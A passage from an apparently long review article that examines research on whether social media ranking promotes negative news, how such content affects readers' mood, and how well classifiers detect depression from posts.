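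Users also reposted high-arousal negative content more. Knutson and colleagues ranked each post against others from the same source and year so that an outlet's size would not distort the comparison. Posts with such content ranked 3.27 percentiles higher on average than posts without it. The advantage was 1.46 percentiles for a perfectly balanced source, 5.30 for the source furthest to the left and 5.73 for the one furthest to the right. Posts with positive content ranked lower than other posts. The link between bias and high-arousal negative content was clearest for politics, weaker for business, and absent for sport, health, crime, culture and science.

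Unexpectedly, the reposting advantage of high-arousal negative posts stayed level among the more biased half of the sources but grew by about 0.4 percentiles a year among the more balanced half. In Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* (2024), Knutson attributes this to balanced outlets following biased ones in chasing engagement. That may be right, but readers do the reposting, so their habits may have changed rather than editors'. The news itself may also have become more alarming. In addition, Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, which changed the posts people had a chance to repost, and a straight-line trend over ten years cannot isolate its effect.

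### Clicking, sharing and the choice of audience

Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, studied an earlier step, when a user first brings an article to a platform. They counted Facebook and Twitter posts linking to 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Post and the New York Times published from 2019 to 2021. Negative articles received 91% more posts than other articles. They received 98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter, or 61% more when retweets were included.

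These figures are much larger than Upworthy's 2.3% per word, but Watson and colleagues compared different stories, whereas Upworthy's visitors saw different headlines for the same story. An article about a bombing is both more negative and more important than one about a flower show. The researchers adjusted for many characteristics of the articles, and for topic in a further check, but such adjustments only partly account for importance. Some of the extra sharing is probably due to the event rather than the article's tone.

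The effect also depended on the subject. Negativity increased sharing of political articles more when they were about the side the newspaper opposes. The results for sports articles were mixed. Watson and colleagues wonder whether Facebook's algorithms explain why negativity made more difference there than on Twitter. But the two platforms have different users, and the researchers had to collect the counts for each by different methods.

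Positive content spreads better in some settings. Watson and colleagues cite a study in which positive New York Times articles were more likely to reach the paper's "most emailed" list, and another in which positivity predicted the sharing of Dutch news better than negativity did. A third study, of more than 4,400 Facebook posts from American and British news sources, found no significant effect of tone on resharing. During election campaigns in Albania and Kosovo, negative posts by news media attracted fewer comments, reactions and reshares. *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* cites earlier work in which positive content also did better among science articles and posts about the Olympic Games.

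Differences in audience may explain part of the disagreement. The same review describes evidence that people share positive things more with those they are close to and negative things more with distant contacts. Someone may therefore choose a different article to email to a sister than to post to 800 followers. If this pattern is general, negative news should have its largest advantage on platforms where most of what people see comes from strangers.

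Unlike a click, which is private, a share tells other people something about the person who shares. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is why, on Upworthy, fearful words reduced clicks and angry words made no clear difference, although earlier research had linked both emotions to sharing. If they are right, a ranker that gives most weight to clicks would favour sad headlines, and one that gives most weight to replies and shares would favour angry posts. This would fit the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which Twitter's ranker amplified anger much more than sadness.

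### How publishers respond

Publishers need the ranker to show their posts, so they have a reason to produce more of any kind of story it rewards. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, estimates that newspapers choose the political slant of their Facebook posts to gain views, and that they give no significant additional weight to comments and shares. Newsrooms have hired people for social media work since at least 2009, when the New York Times appointed its first social media editor. The wording of a post matters a great deal because, according to research that Shen cites, people share about three-quarters of news links on Facebook without opening them.

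In March 2016, Twitter switched from a chronological to a ranked feed. Erwan Dujeancourt and Marcel Garz studied the effect on German newspapers, using the same papers' Facebook posts to estimate what would have happened without the switch. Jönköping University's *The effects of algorithmic content selection on user engagement with news* (2024) reports that likes rose by 20% and retweets by 15% within 30 days. Engagement with sensationalist content grew more than engagement with quality news, and outlets and topics that were already popular gained the most. Editors who saw these numbers would have had a reason to publish more sensational stories, but the summary does not report whether any did.

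Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, found that German newspapers posted more serious news in response to changes in Facebook's ranking. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook updated the ranking to show people more high-quality news. The researchers compared the newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions to account for how much political news there was to report, since an election or a scandal would increase political coverage in both. Relative to print, the number of Facebook posts about substantive political issues rose by about 30%, and each outlet's posts covered a wider range of political viewpoints. The incentive to post what the ranking favors can also make posts more negative, as the Polish party's estimate of its own posts suggests.

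Shen's study also tests tone more directly, by comparing the online and print headlines of the same articles in eleven American newspapers from 2017 to 2024. The online headlines were more negative on average and more politically slanted. Facebook's ranking could be responsible, but so could search engines or the tastes of online readers.

On 19 July 2022, after tests the year before, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in users' feeds. Comparing the three weeks before and after, Shen found that average views of news posts fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, while engagement per view hardly changed. This suggests that the ranking had changed but readers' tastes had not. If the ranking had been making online headlines differ from print ones, the difference should then have shrunk.

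They did for political slant. Before the announcement, the more political a story's print headline was, the further its online headline tended to depart from it. This relationship weakened by about 43% after the announcement, but the equivalent relationship for tone did not weaken.

The result counts against the idea that Facebook's ranking made these headlines more negative, but it is not decisive. The announcement concerned politics, while Shen's test of tone compared emotional print headlines with neutral ones rather than political stories with other stories, so it could easily have missed a change limited to political news. Three weeks may also be too short for editors to drop a habit acquired over years, particularly if negative headlines still bring in readers from other sites.

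### Separating the ranker from readers and editors

Headline trials and share counts show what people respond to, but they do not isolate the effect of a recommender. People may choose negative stories in any feed, and editors may publish many of them for their own reasons. To show that ranking adds negative news, researchers would have to hold constant what editors publish and whom each reader follows.

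To measure how much negativity the ranker adds, researchers could repeat Milli and colleagues' comparison of ranked and chronological posts, using only news posts and rating the tone of both sets in the same way. If, to use invented numbers, 47% of the newest posts were negative and 60% of the ranked ones were, the ranker would have added 13 percentage points.

Some of those 13 points could still reflect the reader's own preferences, because the ranker learned from their clicks. To find out how much the company's choices contribute, researchers would need to randomly vary the ranker's weights between users. If the negative share dropped from 60% to 50% when comments and shares counted for less, the weights would account for ten of the 13 points. The experiment would have to be short, or publishers would adapt to the new weights and change the supply of news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm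 Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists the need to control for supply among the open problems in measuring the effect of Facebook's ranking changes.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 make part of this comparison, but none makes all of it for the tone of news. Milli and colleagues studied tweets in general and political tweets, not news stories specifically. Shen used a mathematical model that attributes views to the ranker and engagement per view to the reader. By this estimate, Facebook's ranking before mid-2022 roughly tripled the advantage that slanted posts would have had from readers' preferences alone. Shen did not make the same calculation for negative posts.

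The model also assumes that a post's views depend only on the ranker, although sharing can also add views. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) found that sharing reliably predicts viewing for 130,448 widely circulated links on Facebook from 2017 to 2022. They also examined how this relationship varied with the audience's politics, the source's credibility and changes to the algorithm. Adding tone ratings to their data would show whether negative stories received more views than their shares would predict.

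## What negative content does to the reader's mood

Researchers have tested whether negative content lowers people's mood in studies lasting from a couple of minutes to a year. The shortest studies provide the best evidence of cause, because researchers can easily assign people at random to watch a news clip but can hardly control what they read for months.

### A few minutes of bad news

*Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buchanan, Aknin and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments. In the first, 299 people spent at least two minutes reading a live Twitter feed of covid news, read a feed about kind acts during the pandemic, or saw nothing. They then rated feelings such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant" from 1 to 5. Positive feelings averaged 2.38 after the news and 2.74 among those who saw nothing, a gap of 0.42 SD. Optimism did not change significantly.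 In the second experiment, 603 people watched a YouTuber react to covid news or to kind acts for about four minutes, or saw nothing. The video about covid news lowered positive feelings by 0.40 SD and optimism by 0.28 SD.

Negative feelings were slightly stronger after the news in both experiments, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The people who saw nothing are an imperfect comparison group, since a few minutes of any video might dampen someone's mood. However, people who saw kind acts felt about as positive as those who saw nothing, which suggests that watching a video does not in itself dampen mood.

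In *Buffering the effects of bad news*, Buchanan and Sandstrom (2023) measured mood before and after clips lasting one to three minutes, in four experiments with 1,140 people. After news footage of a terrorist attack in Manchester or London, positive feelings fell by 0.36 to 0.67 points on a five-point scale, and negative feelings rose by 0.56 to 1.16 points. But positive feelings also fell after some clips meant to be neutral. In one experiment, they fell by 0.92 points after an old weather forecast, more than after footage of a bombing (0.67 points). Participants' comments suggest that the forecast bored them. Negative feelings fell or stayed level after the neutral clips, so their rise after the attack footage is better evidence that bad news upset people than the fall in positive feelings.

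Some participants watched footage of an attack and of people helping afterwards. Their positive feelings did not fall on average, although their negative feelings still rose. An amusing clip of a pilot drawing a Christmas tree also weakened the effect. Most feeds mix distressing and pleasant posts, so a reader's mood may depend on the other posts as well as on the number of distressing ones.

A small trial gave a similar result with longer exposure. *Negative affect mediates the association between negative news exposure and eye-tracking measures* reports that 42 students watched 15 minutes of negative news clips on one visit and 15 minutes of other news on another, in random order. Their negative feelings rose significantly when they watched the negative news. Because each student watched both kinds, differences between students could not explain the result.

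These experiments measured mood immediately after the news, and the effect may not last. In other experiments, people in the United States tried to avoid the news for a week, and people in Poland tried to follow more of it for two weeks. Their wellbeing did not differ clearly from that of randomly assigned comparison groups. But they changed what they read only modestly. The Americans avoiding news still made about 3.9 visits a day to news sites, compared with 5.2 in the comparison group, and news accounted for only about 3% of people's web visits to begin with.

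### Browsing and mood in both directions

Mood may also influence what people choose to read. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) studied both how mood affects what people read and how what they read affects mood, with 1,145 participants.

| Study | People | Procedure | Main result | Were people assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287 | Browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days | People who read more negative pages had more symptoms (correlation 0.13) | No, observational |
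| 2 | 447 | Browsed for 30 minutes on one day | Same pattern (correlation 0.14) | No, observational |
| 3 | 102 | Read negative or neutral pages, then browsed freely | Negative pages were followed by lower mood and more negative browsing | No, only the pages were random |
| 4a | 109 | Chose search results with or without mood labels | People with labels chose fewer negative pages | No, only the searches were random |
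| 4b | 200 | Chose search results with mood labels | Mood was better after more positive pages | No, everyone saw labels |

In the first two studies, participants submitted their browsing history. The researchers extracted the text of each page and calculated the percentage of words that a standard word list rates as strongly negative, such as "despise" and "danger", or strongly positive, such as "delicious" and "admire". Negative words made up about 3% of the text on average.

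Like other word counts, this method ignores context, and it also ignores pictures and video. Its scores still agreed more closely with people's ratings of how negative pages were (0.71, where 1 is perfect) than the scores of the language model the researchers tried (0.47). The analysis did not cover text behind a login, which excludes most of what people see in a social media feed.

Participants also completed nine questionnaires on conditions including depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and alcohol problems. The negativity of people's browsing had correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 with their symptoms, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The link was similar for all three groups of symptoms the researchers examined, so negative browsing was not specific to depression. Positive words had no consistent link with symptoms.

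The researchers asked 164 people in the first study and 400 in the second how happy they felt immediately before and after browsing. People whose mood was one standard deviation (SD) better beforehand then read pages that were 0.08 SD less negative in the first study and 0.10 SD less negative in the second. Both results were only just statistically significant. After allowing for mood at the start, each additional SD of negativity in the pages was followed by a mood 0.04 SD lower in the first study and 0.09 SD lower in the second. The order of events helps to establish cause, because the pages cannot have caused the mood that people reported before reading them. But a bad day at work could still make someone both look for gloomy pages and feel worse afterwards.

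Study 3 was meant to test cause. Participants read two pages, drawn either from six very negative pages or from six neutral ones. People in the earlier studies had visited all twelve. Mood was lower after the negative pages, and the type of page accounted for about 15% of the variation that starting mood, age and gender left unexplained. The article prints the two average moods the wrong way round, but its regression and text both indicate that the negative group felt worse. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Negative words made up 3.4% of the text the negative group chose and 2.6% of the text the neutral group chose, a difference of 0.44 SD.

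Kelly and Sharot conclude that negative content lowers mood and that low mood leads people to more negative content. The first claim is consistent with the randomised experiments with news clips, but the second is less secure because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They recruited the groups within 35 minutes of each other, using identical adverts, and participants did not know there were two groups. This probably made the groups similar, but less reliably than random assignment would have. The researchers also excluded 37 of the 139 participants because their browsing contained too little text to analyse. If reading the negative pages made some people stop browsing, the remaining groups may have differed.

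The later browsing might also reflect curiosity rather than mood. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial even if the story did not upset them. Researchers could isolate the effect of mood by changing people's mood without introducing a topic, for example with music, and then recording what they choose to read.

In study 4a, participants chose between a negative, a neutral and a positive result for the same Google search. One group saw a scale beside each result showing whether the page generally made people feel better or worse. That group chose fewer negative pages, a difference that was only just statistically significant. It also chose more positive pages, but that difference fell just short of significance. In study 4b, everyone saw the scales. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24% of the time, and felt better after the more positive pages.

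Study 4b had no group without the labels, so it does not show that they improved mood. People could also see from the labels how a page was supposed to make them feel, which may have influenced their ratings. Kelly and Sharot advise against labelling pages by emotion alone, because an unpleasant page about smoking and cancer could save someone's life.

The studies did not test whether people's symptoms get worse after they browse negative content, although Sharot told MIT News that they do. Participants completed the symptom questionnaires only once, and the change after browsing was in their mood, over a few minutes. The researchers manipulated mood because symptoms are hard to change that quickly. They suggest that repeated dips in mood could eventually affect symptoms, which is plausible, but establishing it would take weeks or months of data.

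### A year of phone screens

Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, collected data over a much longer period, following 145 adults (average age 45) for up to a year. Software on their phones took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use, producing more than 111 million images. Unlike the browsing histories, the screenshots included social media, private messages and videos.

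A computer vision model used the objects, scenes and faces in each image to score its valence, from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), and its arousal, from 1 (calm) to 9 (exciting). In an earlier test on phone screenshots, the model's scores matched people's ratings fairly well for arousal (0.61) but less well for valence (0.40). The model may also miss the meaning of text, so it could score a message announcing a death as neutral.

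About every two weeks, participants completed an anxiety questionnaire and a depression questionnaire, the CES-D, which is scored from 0 to 60. The researchers compared participants with one another to see whether those whose screens were more negative overall were more depressed. They also compared each participant's responses over time to see whether symptoms were worse when the person's screen was more negative than usual for them.

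When a person's content was one standard deviation (SD) more negative than usual, their depression score at the next questionnaire averaged 0.36 points higher. The average score was 14, and people's usual scores had an SD of about 11, so the difference was around 0.03 SD. Because this compares people with themselves, stable differences such as personality can't explain the result, but events such as a bereavement could.

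In comparisons between people, negative content on screen was not significantly linked to depression scores, but the estimate was very imprecise. For each standard deviation of more negative content, the data are compatible with scores from about 5 points lower to 4 points higher. The study therefore cannot rule out that people who see more negative content on their screens are more depressed than others.

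The within-person link between negative content and depressive symptoms was strongest when the content was also low in arousal, which suggests gloomy content more than alarming content. Negative content was not linked to anxiety on average, but only when it was also low in arousal. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker amplified anger, a high-arousal emotion, much more than sadness. If both findings hold more widely, the negative posts that rankers promote most may not be the ones most closely linked to depressive symptoms. This is tentative because the image model had limited accuracy.

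The link between negative content and depression also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 1.74 points, nearly five times the average link. If the individual links followed a bell curve, about four in ten people would have had lower depression scores when their screens were more negative. Some people may find comfort in a sad film or a frank conversation with a friend.

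The study cannot show whether negative content worsened people's mood or people in a low mood looked at more negative content. Kelly and colleagues describe the content as predicting later symptoms, but the questionnaires asked how people had felt over the preceding week or two, when the software was also recording their screens. The statistical model also did not include the previous depression score. Someone who was already low on Monday could have looked at gloomier content on Tuesday and reported the low mood on Friday. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not establish cause.

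### Mood during everyday Twitter use

In experience sampling, researchers ask people about their mood several times a day instead of relying on their memory of the past fortnight. For *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024) sent 252 American Twitter users five surveys a day for a week in 2021. Each survey asked whether they had used Twitter in the past half hour and how they had felt. The researchers analysed 6,218 responses and adjusted for each person's answers in the previous survey.

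When people had used Twitter, their wellbeing (positive feelings minus negative ones) was 0.10 SD lower than when they had not. Outrage was 0.19 SD higher and boredom 0.22 SD higher, while anxiety showed no clear change. Their sense of belonging was also 0.11 SD higher. For comparison, talking to someone in person was associated with a 0.15 SD rise in wellbeing.

People's reasons for using Twitter suggest that selection played a part. Wellbeing was 0.25 SD lower when they had gone there to distract themselves from stressful events, a much larger difference than for Twitter use in general, but the stress presumably came before the Twitter use. When they scrolled through the feed, wellbeing was only 0.08 SD lower. Outrage was higher when people had been looking for information, which could mean that the news angered them or that angry people went looking for news.

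Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Twitter use affected people's feelings or the reverse, because the questions about both covered the same half hour. They also did not record which tweets people saw. They had registered hypotheses in advance but changed their analysis after collecting the data, and no longer count the study as preregistered. The results are better treated as ideas to test in experiments than as tests of a prediction.

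### Measuring doomscrolling

Doomscrolling is reading bad news online repeatedly and struggling to stop, even though it is unpleasant. *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults* (Li and Yin, 2026) distinguishes it from problematic social media use, which need not involve anything negative. Someone can see a lot of bad news without doomscrolling, for example by watching one grim bulletin each evening and then switching off.

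Researchers usually measure doomscrolling with the 15-item Doomscrolling Scale, on which people rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. One statement, quoted in *‘I cannot see ahead’*, a study of earthquake survivors in Türkiye, is "I feel like I am addicted to negative news". Other studies use a four-item version or a separate Social Media Doomscrolling Scale. According to *Psychometric Validation of the Arabic Doomscrolling Scale*, the original scale had a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, so people answer its items very consistently. That does not show whether their answers match what they actually read, which researchers could check against phone records.

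Li and Yin combined results from 21 studies and found that doomscrolling had a correlation of 0.35 with both depression and anxiety, 0.51 with general psychological distress and −0.25 with life satisfaction. They rated the certainty of all these findings as very low. Results varied so much that a new study of depression could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.14 to 0.71. Most of the studies surveyed people only once.

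A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12% of the variation in depression, compared with the 2% of symptom variation that Kelly and Sharot found using people's actual browsing. Compulsive reading may be more closely tied to depression than negative reading in general, but the way researchers measure doomscrolling probably also contributes to the difference. A person who says they feel addicted to bad news is already reporting distress, and someone who is depressed may describe their reading habits as worse than a log would show.

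A common cause is also likely in some of these samples, since earthquake survivors have reasons both to feel distressed and to keep checking the news.

### Exposure, selection and the recommender

The evidence that negative content worsens mood is strong over minutes but weak over longer periods. Several randomised experiments found that bad news worsened mood immediately, but the links with depressive symptoms come from observational studies. The evidence that mood influences what people choose to read is less direct over both timescales. The mood people reported before browsing only slightly predicted what they read, and study 3 could not separate mood from curiosity. Some support comes from earlier research, cited by Kelly and Sharot, in which people with depression tended to choose material that kept them sad.

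If low mood leads people to read more negative pages and those pages lower their mood, the two effects form a feedback loop, but the browsing data suggest it is weak. In study 2, people whose mood was one SD below average read pages about 0.1 SD more negative, and each SD of negativity was followed by a mood about 0.09 SD lower. If these associations were causal, one pass through the loop would lower mood by a further 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 SD, less than a hundredth of the original dip, so the effect would fade instead of growing.

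Kelly and Sharot raise the possibility that a recommender could strengthen the loop by responding to a slightly gloomier choice with a much gloomier feed. They add that recommendations could also hide part of the link between mood and browsing by leading people to pages they would not have looked for. None of their studies changed a recommender, and neither did the news experiments, the phone-screen study or the Twitter surveys, so none of this research can show which happens.

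The news experiments allow a rough estimate of how much a ranker could affect mood by changing the share of negative items. Reading only covid news lowered positive feelings by about 0.4 SD compared with reading nothing. Suppose a ranker raised the negative share of a feed by 13 percentage points, as in the invented example of 47% and 60%. If the effect were proportional, positive feelings would fall by about 0.13 × 0.4 = 0.05 SD. The true figure could be higher if the effect built up over months, or lower if people got used to the news. It would also be larger for anyone whose feed changed more. A simple trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.05 SD.

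## Detecting signs of depression in social media posts

Researchers can't ask all of a platform's millions of users how they feel, so to study depression on that scale they often use software that estimates it from what people post. The software checks posts for signals such as frequent use of the word "I" and gives each person a score or a probability.

### Building a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts people or posts into groups, in this case "depressed" and "not depressed". To build one, researchers need examples with known answers, called labels. A questionnaire such as the PHQ-8 gives a label based on symptoms, but researchers have to recruit people to answer it and persuade them to share their posts. Medical records contain professional diagnoses, but they miss people who never saw a doctor.

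Other labels are much easier to collect. Researchers can search for people who announce a diagnosis, using phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression today", an example from *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter*. They can also treat everyone who posts in a support forum, such as Reddit's r/depression, as depressed. These are proxy labels, because they record online behavior that may or may not accompany the illness. Relatives and therapists also post in support forums, and someone who announces a diagnosis may since have recovered.

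In some datasets, annotators judge whether posts sound depressed only by reading them. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) call this circular in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, because the same text is used both to define depression and to predict it.

After choosing a label, researchers collect posts from the labelled people and from a comparison group. The posts should cover the same period for both groups. Otherwise the classifier may learn to distinguish the groups by events at the time, such as an election, rather than by signs of depression.

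Researchers next turn the text into numbers, called features. The simplest method is to count words from fixed lists, as in the studies of headlines and browsing. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists often use, has lists for categories such as sadness, health and first-person pronouns. Another method counts individual words and short sequences, such as "so tired", without deciding in advance which ones matter. A third uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers may also add features that describe behaviour, such as how often someone posts at night.

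Training assigns each feature a weight so that the classifier's scores match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test the classifier on people whose posts were not used in training, because a program with thousands of features can fit its training examples by coincidence. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide people into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested once.

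### One post scored in two ways

Suppose someone writes: "I was awake until four again. I can't see the point of me, but the sad songs are really great." The post has 20 words. A word-count classifier with invented weights and a baseline of −3 would score it like this:

| Category | Words found | Share of post | Weight per point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | I, I, me | 15% | +0.10 | +1.5 |
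| Negative emotion | sad | 5% | +0.20 | +1.0 |
| Positive emotion | great | 5% | −0.10 | −0.5 |

The total is −3 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.5 = −1, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*) = 27%. The word "sad" raises the score even though it describes songs. The most worrying phrase, "I can't see the point of me", raises it only because it contains the pronouns "I" and "me".

A language model can consider the whole sentence. Researchers could instruct it to rate each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms from 0 to 3 and to quote its evidence. It might give 2 for poor sleep, 2 for feeling bad about oneself and 1 for low mood, and report no evidence on the other five. These ratings involve guesswork, because the word "again" doesn't show how many nights the writer slept badly. The writer may also have symptoms that the post doesn't mention, since few people post about their appetite. If the five missing items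 count as zero, the total is 5 out of 24, well below the cut-off of 10.

Both methods combine many posts by the same person. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* describes a model that answers 23 set questions about each participant's text. The researchers compare its answers with the person's PHQ-8 responses and with LIWC counts. *Transforming social media text into predictive tools for depression through AI* describes an approach that finds the posts most relevant to each question on the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) and then predicts the person's answer.

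### From Twitter surveys to medical records

For *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues paid 1,583 people 90 cents each in 2012 to complete the CES-D, the depression questionnaire that the phone-screen study also used. About 40% agreed to share their Twitter posts. After exclusions, 476 users remained, and the researchers classed 171 of them as depressed, using a cut-off of 22 out of 60.

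The depressed users posted 38% less than the others and were more active late in the evening. They used first-person singular pronouns 68% more and words from a list of depression-related terms 89% more. A classifier with 188 features was correct about 70% of the time, a modest gain over the 64% accuracy of labeling everyone "not depressed". Of the people it flagged as depressed, 74% were actually depressed.

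The comparison had some weaknesses. The two sets of posts covered different periods, as the depressed users' posts came from the year before their reported onset of depression and the others' came from the year before the survey. The article also describes all 476 people as having reported a diagnosis. If so, the comparison group had a history of depression but few symptoms at the time of the survey, which may have made the groups harder to tell apart.

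Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, identified depression by diagnosis instead of by questionnaire. They recruited patients at an American emergency department and found 114 who had a recorded diagnosis of depression and had written at least 500 words on Facebook before it. They compared each of these patients with five who had no diagnosis of depression, using only what all six had posted before the date of the diagnosis.

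The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with depression than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.69 when the classifier used the language of posts, 0.57 when it used age, sex and race, and 0.54 when it used posting times. When it used only posts from the six months before the diagnosis, for a smaller group who had written enough, the AUC was 0.72. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the six-month window ended three months before the diagnosis.

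Among the LIWC categories, first-person singular pronouns had the strongest link with a later diagnosis, followed by sadness. Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude that the classifier was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, whose accuracy they took from another study that compared questionnaires with insurance records. But records are an imperfect standard. If a questionnaire correctly detects depression that no doctor has noticed, that counts as an error. A depression code may also mean only that the patient mentioned having had depression in the past.

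Language sometimes adds little to what age and gender already predict about depression. In *Head versus heart*, predictions from age and gender alone correlated with depression scores at 0.25. Predictions from Facebook posts reached 0.28 with LIWC and 0.31 with BERT, an early language model, and combining BERT with age and gender gave 0.32. The language of depression also overlapped heavily with that of loneliness.

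### What large language models have added

Language models handle context better than word counts do, but published studies have not found them clearly more accurate. Fisher and colleagues combined results from studies that had checked depression independently of the text, for example with a questionnaire. They left out studies that relied only on social media, partly because the labels in those studies were circular. Average accuracy was 80% and the average AUC was 0.79. Classifiers based on transformers, the design behind modern language models, were right 81% of the time, the same as traditional classifiers. Classifiers with word-category features did best, at 86%, but only five studies used them.

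These averages are probably optimistic, since Fisher and colleagues used the best-performing model from each study. More than half of the results in their wider review also came from one collection of interviews and its extensions, which use PHQ-8 scores as labels. Interviewers can ask about mood directly, which gives clearer evidence than social media posts about other subjects. Accuracy averaged 84% for structured interviews and 70% for conversations with therapists.

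Accuracy can also mislead when few people are depressed. One study in the review used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom were depressed. Its classifier was 92.5% accurate but found only 13% of the depressed patients. Classifying every patient as not depressed would have been about 97% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of depressed people correctly identified and the share of others correctly identified as not depressed. Balanced accuracy averaged 71% across the 16 studies for which Fisher and colleagues could calculate it.

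*Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) compares methods of detecting depression using HelaDepDet, a dataset of social media posts labelled at four levels, from minimal to severe. The best method used a language model to summarise the posts, turned the summaries into embeddings and trained a simple classifier on them. Its ratings were correct 58% of the time, significantly more often than those of a language model that rated the posts directly, without training on labelled examples.

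*Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine general-purpose models with models trained for the task, using the DepressionEmo dataset. The general-purpose models were competitive. But the dataset's labels are emotions, which other language models assigned to the posts by majority vote. A good result therefore shows that a model agrees with those models about the emotions in a post, not that the writer was depressed.

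Most of the 18 relevant studies in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a review from May 2026, found that extra training on labelled examples was crucial. In one, GPT-4 without such training did no better than the older GPT-3.5 with it. Much of this work used models far weaker than the best available in late 2026, so its results may understate what a language model can now infer from a text.

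The best-known series of public tests is eRisk, an annual competition. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes its ninth edition. For the 2026 task on early detection, *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry that learns when to stop reading and decide. In another task, software interviews up to 20 simulated people and estimates their BDI-II scores, which range from 0 to 63. Each simulated person is a small language model with a set depression profile, so even a perfect result would show only that one program can recover the profile given to another. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) reports that one team's first prototype gave substantially different totals when it interviewed the same simulated person again.

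### Why most people flagged may not be depressed

As with the PHQ-8, the usefulness of a flag depends on how common depression is among the people tested. Sensitivity is the share of depressed people that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of people without depression that it does not flag. Suppose a platform applies a classifier with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity to 1,000 users, 10% of whom are depressed.

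| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier detects 70% of depressed people and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In a population of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, it would flag 250 people, of whom only 70, or 28%, are depressed. It would also miss 30 depressed people. In a test set of 1,000 people where half are depressed, it would flag 350 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so 78% of its flags would be right. Many datasets contain a far larger share of depressed people than the general population does, so their figures can make a classifier look much more useful than it would be on a real platform.

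The platform could reduce false alarms by flagging only people with very high scores, but it would then miss more people who are depressed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. A wrong flag does little harm if the user only sees a link to a helpline, but it does a good deal more if an insurer finds out.

### Tracking averages with a weak test

A classifier that is often wrong about individuals can still detect a change in a large group, because many of its errors cancel out. The share of people it flags is:

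flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

With the figures above, the classifier flags 25% of users. If the true rate of depression rises from 10% to 12%, the flagged share rises to 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 26%, an increase of one percentage point instead of two. A comparison of two groups of 100,000 people could still detect this increase, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points. In groups of 500, chance could easily produce a gap of several points, which would hide the change.

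*Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* cites an analysis of 28,749 Facebook users in which mood, as estimated from posts, worsened from summer to winter. This seasonal pattern is plausible even if many of the individual estimates were wrong.

Estimating the rate of depression from the flagged share works only if the error rates stay the same. Suppose a war begins and more people write about death and fear. If this lowers specificity from 80% to 78%, the flagged share rises from 25% to 26.8% without anyone becoming depressed. A researcher using the old error rates would conclude that depression had risen from 10% to 13.6%. More data would not help, because the error pushes everyone's scores in the same direction.

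Comparisons between feeds have the same weakness. People who see more bad news will probably write about it more, so their posts may contain more negative words whether or not they feel worse. To rule this out, researchers could give a questionnaire to a sample of people from each group and check that the classifier is equally accurate in both.

### Proxy labels tested on patients

A classifier can do well on new people labelled the same way as its training data and still fail to detect the illness. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They trained three classifiers on Twitter users with proxy labels and a fourth on the posts of diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. They tested all four on 20 other patients and nine other healthy volunteers.

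| Label used in training | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Says they have schizophrenia | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Says so, and clinicians judge it genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

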